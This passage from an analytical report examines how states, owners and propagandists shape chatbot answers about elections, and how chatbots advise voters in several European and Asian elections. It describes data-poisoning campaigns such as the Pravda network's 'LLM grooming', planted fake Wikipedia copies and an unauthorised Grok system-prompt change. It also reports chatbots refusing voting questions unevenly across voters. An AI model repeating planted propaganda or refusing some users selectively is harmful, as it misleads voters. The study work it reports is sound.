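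The American and Chinese governments also hope to spread their values abroad through AI, though neither ambition amounts to a plan to influence a particular election. The American AI Action Plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values", as ChinaFile notes. Chinese scholars and officials have talked of using AI to gain "discourse power" internationally, according to CEPA.

People who use Chinese models often respond to complaints about censorship by saying that American companies restrict their models too. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that this is a false equivalence because "the key distinction is intent". She argued that American restrictions are typically about safety and open to public debate, while the Chinese state imposes its restrictions and allows no appeal. The American government's campaign against "woke"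 AI weakens her point about safety, since it tries to change models for political reasons. Her point about appeals is stronger, because an American company could challenge an order in court, probably on free speech grounds, and its employees could tell a newspaper.

China has tighter legal control over its developers than the United States does, but American chatbots reach many more foreign voters. The American government would find it harder than the Chinese government to order a developer to favour one party in a European election and to keep that order secret, but an American order would do much more damage if it worked.

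### Owners with political aims of their own

An owner may be able to change a chatbot's answers just by rewriting its system prompt. The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked about unrelated things. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not name the person. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims, but that doesn't prove he knew about the change. Erikson cites a different intervention, in which xAI changed Grok so that it would be "politically incorrect", and notes that the chatbot has produced racist and antisemitic material.

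Schneier on Security goes further and says Musk shaped Grok to reflect his own ideology. Tests only partly support this. Buyl and colleagues found that Grok was favourable towards national-sovereignty figures, which fits Musk's politics, but Grok's ratings of Trump and Zelensky in March 2025 did not. Either Musk had not tried to change those answers or the attempts had failed.

Musk has been open about wanting to affect elections abroad. He endorsed the Alternative für Deutschland before the German election of 2025 and spoke by video at one of its rallies. Germans could use Grok at the time, so he had a declared interest in the result while controlling a chatbot that voters might consult. There is no evidence that he, or anyone else at xAI, altered Grok to help the party.

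Since the South African episode, xAI has published Grok's system prompts, which makes a crude instruction to favour a party easier to spot. The prompts would not reveal a slant that engineers introduced in post-training, but testers could look for one by giving Grok the same German voter profiles before and after each update.

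## Foreign state media in models built elsewhere

A government can affect a chatbot's answers without owning, regulating or instructing its developer. Models learn from text on the open web, and governments publish a lot of that text. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may also use pages a government agency posted that morning. Either way, an American company's chatbot could repeat Beijing's or Moscow's views without anyone at the company knowing.

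### State media in the training text

The main evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models*, a paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in May 2026. They ran six studies, five of them about China. They looked for state-coordinated media, their term for news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. Their collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

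The first study compared this collection with CulturaX, an open training set drawn from the Common Crawl web archive. A document counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. For some political keywords the share reached almost 24%. The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but that ratio compares copied wording anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When the researchers counted copied wording for both, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the training data.

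Outsiders can't inspect the training text of commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training text therefore probably included state-coordinated media, but memorising these phrases doesn't necessarily affect a model's other answers.

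Only the third study changed a model's training text. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, and continued pre-training one version on scripted Chinese news, another on unscripted Chinese news from state-controlled outlets, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model described China as a democratic country.

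This is good causal evidence that scripted news can shift a small model's answers, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT. Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to dilute the articles, and they came late in training, when text tends to have more effect. The 80% also measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were.

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers should favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, after the researchers translated each pair into one language to hide the original language. When the questions were about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The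 fifth study used another model as the judge and found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The researchers changed only the language of the question, so the language caused the difference. Their evidence that state media explains why the language matters is less direct. Chinese-language text might be more favourable to China even without government scripts, and post-training may also work differently in different languages.

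The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. For countries with less press freedom, the models tended to answer more favourably about the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own account of their work, reports the same result for a newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries.

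Most of that last finding is about governments and their own citizens. A Turkish voter who asks ChatGPT about Turkish politics in Turkish may get an answer that is more favourable to the Turkish government, which would be domestic influence through an American product. It becomes foreign influence when people in another country use the same language, as Russian speakers in Latvia do. Taiwan is another case, because it uses traditional Chinese characters, and training Llama 2 on scripted news from mainland China also made the model's answers in traditional Chinese more favourable to Beijing. But the test questions were about China's leaders and institutions, so nobody knows whether such training would change how a model describes Taiwan's parties.

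Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese government scripts newspaper articles mainly for Chinese readers, and foreign companies later collect them with other training data. This can be foreign influence, but it isn't interference, because nobody aimed the articles at another country's voters. The researchers worry that governments now have a reason to influence models deliberately.

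Independent publishers may be adding to the problem by blocking the programs that collect web pages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, sorted state media in English web archives into government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, and independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, with a sharp jump from late 2024 as independent outlets opted out. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Languages with little text online are more exposed. State media supplied 7.8% of the pages in Belarusian and 17.8% of those in Uyghur, and more than half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets.

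### Web search at the moment of the question

New text can take months to reach a model through training, but a web search can find it within hours. To test how state media affects answers by this second route, Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and gave them articles from one claimant's state media. The answers shifted towards that country's claim, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. This is causal evidence because the researchers chose the articles, but few real searches return only one government's media. When the researchers supplied articles from all the rival claimants, the answers varied less with the language of the question but agreed less often with Wikipedia.

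The sources a chatbot finds depend partly on the user's language. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined which news sites AI systems cited when answering real users. When users asked in a country's national language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the gap. Questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did. The data on languages other than English are thin, and Carragher treats the findings about AI as hypotheses for others to test.

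### Attempts to plant text for chatbots

Some pro-Russian groups already publish text to influence AI models. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites, now usually called Pravda, that spread pro-Russian articles in many European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European model, the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get into AI training data than to attract human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". A NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, as saying that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

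*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin disinformation. One plan, for Germany, set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month on edited articles. Another, dated 14 April 2026, proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, which was to vote on 7 June. The copy would describe invented crimes by a leading politician and be hosted in Turkey to hide its Russian origin.

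As written, the Armenian plan meets all five tests for foreign interference. A firm working for a foreign state intended to influence politics through secrecy and deception, and apparently had a particular election as its target. The plan also needs no help from OpenAI or any other developer. But the files are evidence only of what the agency wanted, and an agency that depends on Kremlin money has good reason to promise a lot. Three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia appeared in January, and their internet provider suspended them two days after the vote. The prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, whom Russian false stories had targeted, won easily. Nobody has shown that a chatbot repeated anything from the sites.

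### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

Tests of chatbots on pro-Kremlin claims have produced very different results. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots for a report in March 2025, and Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* gives the full breakdown. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test from Manchester and Bern, described in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and The Insider reported the results. NPR ran the newest test with NewsGuard and published it in August 2026 as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

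| Test | Questions | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 10 | Repeated the claim 34%, corrected it 48%, gave no real answer 18% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims | 4 | Supported the claim 5%, cited a Pravda site 8% |
| ISD, 2025 | 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine | 4 | Cited a source linked to the Russian state or its disinformation 18% (11% for neutral questions) |
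| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | 6 | Corrected the claim about 75% |

The first two tests took place within weeks of each other, so improvements in the models can't explain much of the gap between 34% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues blame NewsGuard's method. They say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. They also argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. In their own test, 34 of 416 answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim.

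Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible explanations, however. Someone who wants to plant a false story will do best where nobody else has written about the subject, so successful planting would also show up mainly in answers to obscure questions. Elections create many such gaps. A first-time candidate for a regional seat might have only three articles written about them, so one false story would be a quarter of what a chatbot could find.

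In the newest test, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that had appeared since December 2025. Each story got two questions, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

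The rise in corrections from 48% to about 75% probably overstates the improvement, because the claims, the chatbots and the style of question all changed. The newer test was also only in English, for which developers have the most text and staff for checking answers. Google objected that such questions are rare. This is a fair point about how often users meet these falsehoods, but it doesn't excuse the answers they get when they do ask.

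AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and ordinary search links. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's left most of them uncorrected. This matters for elections because more people in the British survey by Yousefi and colleagues got political information from such summaries than from chatbots.

### When the same question gets a different answer in Russian

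An audit by Policy Genome, a project that tests AI models' answers about political conflicts, gives the clearest comparison of the effects of a model's origin and the user's language. Its founder describes the results in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026). He asked six chatbots seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre.

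DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian. In Russian, two of its seven answers (29%) endorsed Kremlin terms, such as calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup", and another (14%) contained misleading facts, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. A Latvian voter could therefore get an accurate account of the war from DeepSeek in English and a partly pro-Kremlin one in Russian. The slant favours Russia, although the developer is Chinese. Russian state media in the training text is a plausible cause, but Samokhodskyi, in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says that the audit does not try to prove intent or causes.

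The developer's country still mattered. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, gave Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. A video shows it writing a correct English answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok never endorsed propaganda in any of the three languages, though 5% to 19% of their answers treated well-established facts as a matter of perspective. Language affected the Chinese and Russian chatbots much more than the American ones.

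### Why replacing the model would not be enough

If a Dutch company trained a new model on the same web archives, it would be training on the same state media, and if its chatbot used the same search engine, it would find the same planted pages. So foreign influence does not require a foreign developer. Replacing ChatGPT with a Dutch chatbot would protect voters if the American government gave OpenAI an order, but it would not protect them from Russian websites.

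Adapting a model to a country's language doesn't reliably help either. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three versions adapted by other developers, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian, on ten disputed wartime narratives, including Russia's claim to Crimea. One of the versions adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. Ten narratives are too few to show that this is typical, but the result is a good reason to test a national model before trusting it.

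Filtering the training data is a more direct remedy. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded propaganda sites, including the Pravda network. It also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects and leaves mostly the official one online. Choosing which topics to filter is also a political judgement. A foreign developer such as OpenAI could block the same sites, but a developer in the region may be more likely to filter well. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that companies' safety teams may have too few people who can read smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

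## What chatbots tell voters and what they decline to answer

A slant in a model's answers can affect an election only if it shows up when voters ask for help choosing a party. Regulators, academics and campaigners have tested this around recent elections in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Hungary, mostly by describing voters' views to chatbots and asking for a recommendation. Nearly all the chatbots were American, and the tests found large errors. These errors don't necessarily reflect American values. An American chatbot could misadvise a Dutch voter because it learned too little about Dutch parties, because its web search reaches only some of their sites, or because it is bad at picking one party out of fifteen.

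These causes should produce different patterns. If the cause is American values, a French model should make different mistakes from American models, which should lean roughly the same way in every country. If the cause is thin or old data, a model should overlook new parties and recommend ones that are no longer running. If the cause is web search, switching it off should change the advice.

### The Dutch elections of 2025 and 2026

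Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots 1,500 invented voter profiles and asked which three parties best fitted each profile, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's Le Chat. The authority compared their answers with results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two Dutch online voting guides.

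*AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Four smaller parties, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly, which suggests a fault. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were polling at only 20% and 16% (The Star, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025), but this comparison is weaker evidence because the profiles were not a sample of Dutch voters.

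Including Mistral, a French chatbot, alongside American ones makes this a rough test of whether the developer's country matters. All four chatbots tended to recommend parties on the left or the far right, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots 'unreliable and biased' in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, so French training doesn't seem to have prevented this. But the authority's announcement gave one combined figure and did not name the chatbot that passed 80%. If all four handled the same number of profiles, the other three averaged about 48%, so one bad chatbot can't account for the whole result. Mistral could still have done noticeably better or worse than the American products.

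The authority blamed the way chatbots work and did not accuse the companies of deliberate bias. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reported the authority's finding that the PVV took the preferences for the right (30% of first choices) and the GroenLinks-PvdA alliance took those for the left (25%). Fame may be part of the reason, since these two had won the most seats at the previous election, in 2023. Yet the centre-right VVD had won only one seat fewer than the alliance, and the chatbots seldom put it first. A model that reduced each profile to "left" or "right" and then named the most typical party would give about this result. Its errors would come from the task and from Dutch political stereotypes, many of them probably learned from Dutch text.

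For the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority added Claude to the test. Fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a local party, according to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, although such parties often win a large part of the vote in Dutch towns. Beeble sells encrypted email, and its article rates the individual chatbots without saying how, so its account should be read with some caution. The overall finding is consistent with a lack of data, because a party that exists in only one town has little written about it online for any developer, French or American, to collect.

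Blocked websites may have made this worse. *Gemeenten blokkeren ChatGPT zonder dat zelf te weten* (Hartholt, 2026) reported in October 2026 that dozens of the country's 342 municipalities were unknowingly keeping AI assistants such as ChatGPT off their websites, mostly because of security settings chosen by their web suppliers. Nobody has shown that these blocks affected the advice in March, and most parties don't publish their programmes on council websites.

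AI voting aids made specifically for Dutch local elections have made mistakes similar to those of general chatbots from California. A briefing note from the Dutch interior ministry, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), describes local press reports that some of these tools listed nonexistent parties and raised subjects outside the council's powers. The maker of one of them, keus.nl, took it offline, calling it an interesting experiment with too many flaws.

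### A German test with real voters' views

The Dutch authority used invented voters. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took the views of 6,022 real Germans from a survey after the 2025 federal election and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash which party each of them should have supported. The survey had recorded each person's position on taxes, immigration and climate policy from 1 to 11, and how much each issue mattered to them from 1 to 5. To judge the advice, the researchers scored the fit between a voter and each party as

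fit = −Σ (importance of the issue × distance between voter and party)

where the sum runs over the three issues and the party positions come from a survey of country experts. A perfect fit scores zero. A voter who puts herself at 9 on immigration, gives it an importance of 5 and considers a party at 7 loses 5 × 2 = 10 points on that issue.

Gemini chose the best-fitting party for 68% of the voters. It recommended the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) too often, to 29% of the sample, while the formula matched 19% with that party. It recommended the far-left Die Linke too rarely, to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. The extra AfD recommendations went mostly to people whom the formula matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. Most of the people who missed a Die Linke recommendation were given the Social Democrats instead. As in the Netherlands, the chatbot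 usually recommended a party on the same side of the political spectrum as the best match, but often the wrong one.

American values are unlikely to explain why Gemini recommended the AfD too often. Questionnaires tend to place American models left of centre, which would predict too few AfD recommendations. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data because journalists and academics write so much about it. Alternatively, Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to recommend parties further right to voters who want less immigration. The study can't separate these explanations. It also gave Gemini spreadsheets of twenty voters at a time, which is very different from a conversation, and it tested no other chatbot.

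### Japan and the Communist Party

The largest of these audits took place in the last week of Japan's campaign for the lower house election of 8 February 2026. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, built 1,100 voter profiles and used them to query five American models on up to seven days, for a total of 36,300 queries. Two of the models were from OpenAI, one was from Google, and two were versions of xAI's Grok, one of which could also search X. Each profile gave a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. Most also included one opinion on the issue the voter cared about most, such as keeping the pacifist clause of the constitution. The prompt, in Japanese, told the model to search the web and pick one of eleven named parties.

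A single opinion often decided which party the models recommended. When a voter profile supported amending the constitution, the models were 50 to 68 percentage points more likely to recommend the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) than when the profile gave no opinion. When it opposed an amendment, they were 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. Other left-leaning opinions, such as those on company donations and defence spending, also led all five models to recommend the Communists, although on each issue at least one other party took the same position.

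The pattern has exceptions that the paper's title omits. The models hardly ever recommended the Communists to voters who wanted a lower consumption tax or more foreign workers. When the profile gave no opinion, three of the five models favoured the LDP, and none recommended the Communists more than 7.3% of the time. A general left-wing bias would have shown up there too.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to what the models can read. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, while Japan's big newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies' web crawlers. The party's site was among the most cited sources for four of the five models. When asked to classify web pages as journalism or public relations, models often mislabeled party pages as journalism, though that label isn't clearly wrong for *Akahata*, which looks and reads like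 any other newspaper.

The study's data give reasons to doubt that open access during the search is the main cause. Grok without X search relied mostly on national newspapers, led by the business daily Nikkei, whereas GPT-5 Mini relied most on party websites. If the Communists' website were pulling the models towards the party, GPT-5 Mini should have shifted more than Grok. But on the constitution, Grok shifted by about 97 points and GPT-5 Mini by 66.

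A follow-up in March 2026 is more informative because the researchers switched web search off. They also tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average effect of a left-leaning opinion on the chance of a Communist recommendation.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 points | +60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 points | +40 points |
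| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 points | +42 points |

Two of the older models, GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, also kept the full effect without search. The effect weakened a lot in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so search seems to matter for those two. An eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused nearly every request without search. So for most of the models, the association between left-wing opinions and the Communist Party was already in the weights. *Akahata*'s openness could still be responsible if developers collected its articles for pre-training, but nobody has tested that.

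Another result looks like stereotyping. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash often recommended the Communists to voters who wanted better relations with China (up 60 and 42 points). Yet the party had told a newspaper that it neither agreed nor disagreed with strengthening those relations, while the Social Democrats and the centre-right party Innovation were in favour. Perhaps the two models associated the party with the Chinese Communist Party. The test format probably also added to the convergence, because the model could name only one party. When three parties fit a voter equally well, a slight preference for the most familiar one can decide nearly every answer.

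None of this looks like an export of American politics, since no American company has an obvious reason to promote Japanese communists. But the audit tested only American models, so it can't show whether a Japanese one would have done better.

### Hungary's missing opposition party

The opposition Tisza Party won Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 with a two-thirds majority, ending Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. Less than three weeks earlier, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, had tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungarian. Its preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (Liberties, 2026), used profiles that copied the positions of Tisza and of Orbán's party, Fidesz, from a local voting advice application. Each row below covers ten conversations in which the tester asked whom to vote for.

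| Chatbot | Profile | Picked out the matching party | Mentioned Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fidesz | 50% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | Tisza | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini | Fidesz | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini | Tisza | 10% | 70% |

ChatGPT never matched the Tisza profile with Tisza, the party that was about to win. In half of those conversations it named the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small opposition party, as the closest fit. DK had little chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament, so a voter who followed the advice would probably have wasted a vote. When testers asked for percentage matches instead, ChatGPT scored many parties but not Tisza. The scores also varied between runs. A single Fidesz profile's match with the same party was 25–35% in one conversation and 60–70% in another.

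Old data would explain much of this. Tisza became a major party only in 2024, and every answer to the Tisza profile discussed parties that were not standing, such as Momentum. Gemini usually mentioned Tisza, so its data included the party, but it may have had little text about the party's policies. A pro-government bias fits the evidence less well, because it would have steered Tisza's supporters towards Orbán's party, Fidesz, rather than another opposition party. Even so, splitting the opposition could have helped Fidesz in a closer race. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon's later summary of the study, does not claim that the errors affected the result.

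A second Hungarian test also suggests that American chatbots have no common favourite. Days before the vote, Lakmusz fact-checkers asked four of them for advice, using questions based on the parties' campaign claims, such as a supposed threat to pensions from Brussels. *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports that Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's message in five of eight answers and Gemini in half, while ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot made no such mistakes. With Tisza's claims, Copilot made five mistakes and the others made one each. The numbers are tiny, but the choice of chatbot mattered more than its country of origin.

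### An American primary for comparison

American chatbots can also give American voters poor advice, so foreign origin is not the whole problem. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026) describes what happened when Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida. The model declined to recommend a candidate, explained what was on the ballot and offered to compare the candidates with his values. On a primary in the 27th district, though, it only repeated the candidates' own claims. One candidate said he cared about affordability, and the model repeated this without checking his voting record or donors.

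That was one conversation, but it shows that a chatbot can be a poor guide to a local race in its developer's own country and language. Hall found the answers shallow, which is a milder complaint than those from Hungary, where Liberties found that answers included the wrong parties. He and Miyazaki had expected AI companies to do worse abroad, where they have less political expertise and fewer contacts with news publishers. If they are right, a company in San Francisco will notice a missing candidate in Florida sooner than a missing party in Budapest. A developer's nationality can then lead to foreign influence through neglect, even if the model doesn't promote foreign values.

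The errors also favored different political sides in different countries. American chatbots directed too many voters to the far right in Germany, the Communists in Japan, a small opposition party in Hungary and parties on both flanks in the Netherlands. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but a shared American outlook seems unlikely to have caused all four results. Old data, familiar names and the demand for a single answer explain more of the errors.

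### What chatbots refuse, and how consistently

Developers know that voting advice is risky for them. Before the 2024 American presidential election, OpenAI wrote that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". According to Hall, most leading models now follow the pattern he saw in Florida, declining to make a recommendation but giving facts about the election and offering a comparison. Grok is an exception, at least in Japan, where no tested version ever refused to name a party.

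Chatbots often don't follow these rules. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. In Hungary, both chatbots often said they could not tell anyone how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. For the Fidesz profile, Gemini skipped the disclaimer and recommended the party outright, but it never did so for Tisza. Liberties suspects that an opening disclaimer makes the rest of the answer more persuasive because the chatbot appears careful and neutral, but the group did not test this on voters.

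In Japan, refusals depended mainly on whether the voter's profile gave an opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 66% of the time when the profile gave none and almost never when it gave one. GPT-5 Mini's refusal rate fell from 55% without an opinion to about 19% with one. Claude Opus 4.6, tested without web search, refused all four requests that lacked an opinion and none that included one. The models seem to have declined because they had nothing to base an answer on, not because of a firm rule against recommending parties.

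GPT-5 Mini's refusals were also uneven. It refused 21% of voters with right-leaning opinions, 16% of those with left-leaning ones, and 38% of those who wanted fewer foreign workers. OpenAI may have trained it to avoid engaging with hostile remarks about immigrants, and that training may also have affected how it answered an ordinary question about voting. Miyazaki and Hall counted any answer that did not open with a party's name as a refusal, so some of these replies may still have contained useful information.

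GPT-5.4 declined to advise Hall in Florida but never refused in the Japanese test. Hall asked an open question in the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI's own system prompt applies. The Japanese test used OpenAI's service for software developers and told the model to write only a party's name on the first line. Either difference could explain the result, so it doesn't establish that developers enforce their rules more strictly at home. Testing that would require putting the same question to the same app in English, Japanese and Hungarian, but each of these audits used only one country's language.

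### Who loses when a chatbot refuses

The Japanese data suggest that refusals can hurt established parties, at least when voters give no opinions, by removing an advantage those parties get from chatbots' answers. This may be partly offset if voters who get no answer fall back on a familiar name or the party they chose last time. Given profiles with no opinions, GPT-4o Mini and the two versions of Grok seldom or never refused, and they recommended the governing LDP between 41% and 50% of the time. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more than half of these requests and recommended the LDP less than 5% of the time. All five models gave few recommendations to Sanseito and Team Mirai, two newer parties that did well in the election.

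The case for answering is strongest for people who don't follow politics or have little education, because they would lose the most from a blanket refusal. In the German study, Gemini's advice would have given just over half the voters a better-fitting party than the one they chose, and about 12% a worse one. The average improvement was 7.84 points, equivalent to moving about 1.5 steps closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. After allowing for the party people had voted for, the predicted gain was 43% larger for those with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

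These gains probably overstate the chatbot's benefit. The formula covers only three issues, so it counts a vote cast because of pensions, the war in Ukraine or a good local candidate as a mistake. People who voted for Die Linke or the left-populist BSW showed by far the largest gains, perhaps partly because they had chosen their party for reasons the survey left out. Atkinson and Saproza accept that voters have many other reasons and call their result a proof of concept. Following the advice would also have moved many moderate conservatives to the AfD.

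How much a chatbot's refusal hurts voters depends on what else they can use. The Dutch voting advice application StemWijzer had nearly 7 million users in the week before the 2017 election, and its German counterpart, Wahl-O-Mat, had over 21 million in 2021. Dutch or German voters whose questions a chatbot declines can get a better-documented answer from these tools in a few minutes, provided the chatbot mentions them. Liberties found that ChatGPT and Gemini rarely pointed Hungarians to more reliable sources. People who already use voting advice applications tend to be young, educated and interested in politics, so a chatbot might do more good by sending everyone else to these applications than by trying to match voters with parties itself.

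### Whether a refusal is a political decision

Hall argues that declining to advise voters is not neutral. He calls it "an absence of a position" that comes from wanting to avoid controversy. He thinks a voter who asks whom to support wants judgement, and that listing candidates' slogans favours whoever writes the best ones. In his view, the chatbot should accept the voter's priorities, check each candidate's record against them and say which disagreements are about facts and which are about values. Hall discloses that he earns consulting income from Meta and other technology businesses, some of which could benefit if chatbots gave more political advice.

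His argument is stronger when the company is foreign. Someone at OpenAI or Google decides what counts as voting advice, whether a chatbot may compare parties and which outside sources it links to, and Dutch voters have no say. A rule written for American elections may also suit other countries poorly. In a two-party election, telling voters which party is the better match sounds like an endorsement, but millions of people in the Netherlands expect a website to tell them which of fifteen parties they agree with. A company that bans such matching everywhere applies an American idea of impartiality to the Netherlands, which has a different one.

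Defenders of refusal can accept that it is a decision but prefer it because answering is also a decision, and one that involves far more of the company's judgement. This is especially true of the version Hall recommends, where the model assesses politicians' honesty and weighs the economic evidence. A refusal doesn't favour any party, and voters can still rely on the newspapers, friends and voting aids they would have used anyway. It is also easier for outsiders to check that a chatbot always refuses than that it always advises fairly.

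Some of the demand for chatbots to refuse voting advice in Europe comes from Europeans. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called on the companies to stop people using their chatbots for this purpose, and the Dutch interior ministry has since held talks with the large providers. Simon wants the companies to withhold personal advice unless it meets high standards of accuracy and openness. A company that agreed to these requests would be deferring to European institutions rather than imposing its own view. But neither request has legal force, and according to the ministry's note, the Dutch government has no means of banning or regulating AI voting aids. Companies can therefore decide for themselves whether to give such advice, unless a country prohibits it by law, as Brazil has done.

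The defence works only if the chatbot abstains. GPT-5 Mini did not abstain when it turned away more opponents of immigration than other voters, and neither did ChatGPT when it avoided an explicit recommendation to Hungarians who leaned towards Tisza but named DK as their closest match. The defence also does not cover a refusal to describe what the parties propose, because that withholds information voters could find in a newspaper. The least intrusive rule would probably be to decline to pick a party, describe every party on the ballot and link to a local voting advice application. The company would still have to choose which application to link to, and these sometimes disagree.

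## Whether chatbot answers change votes

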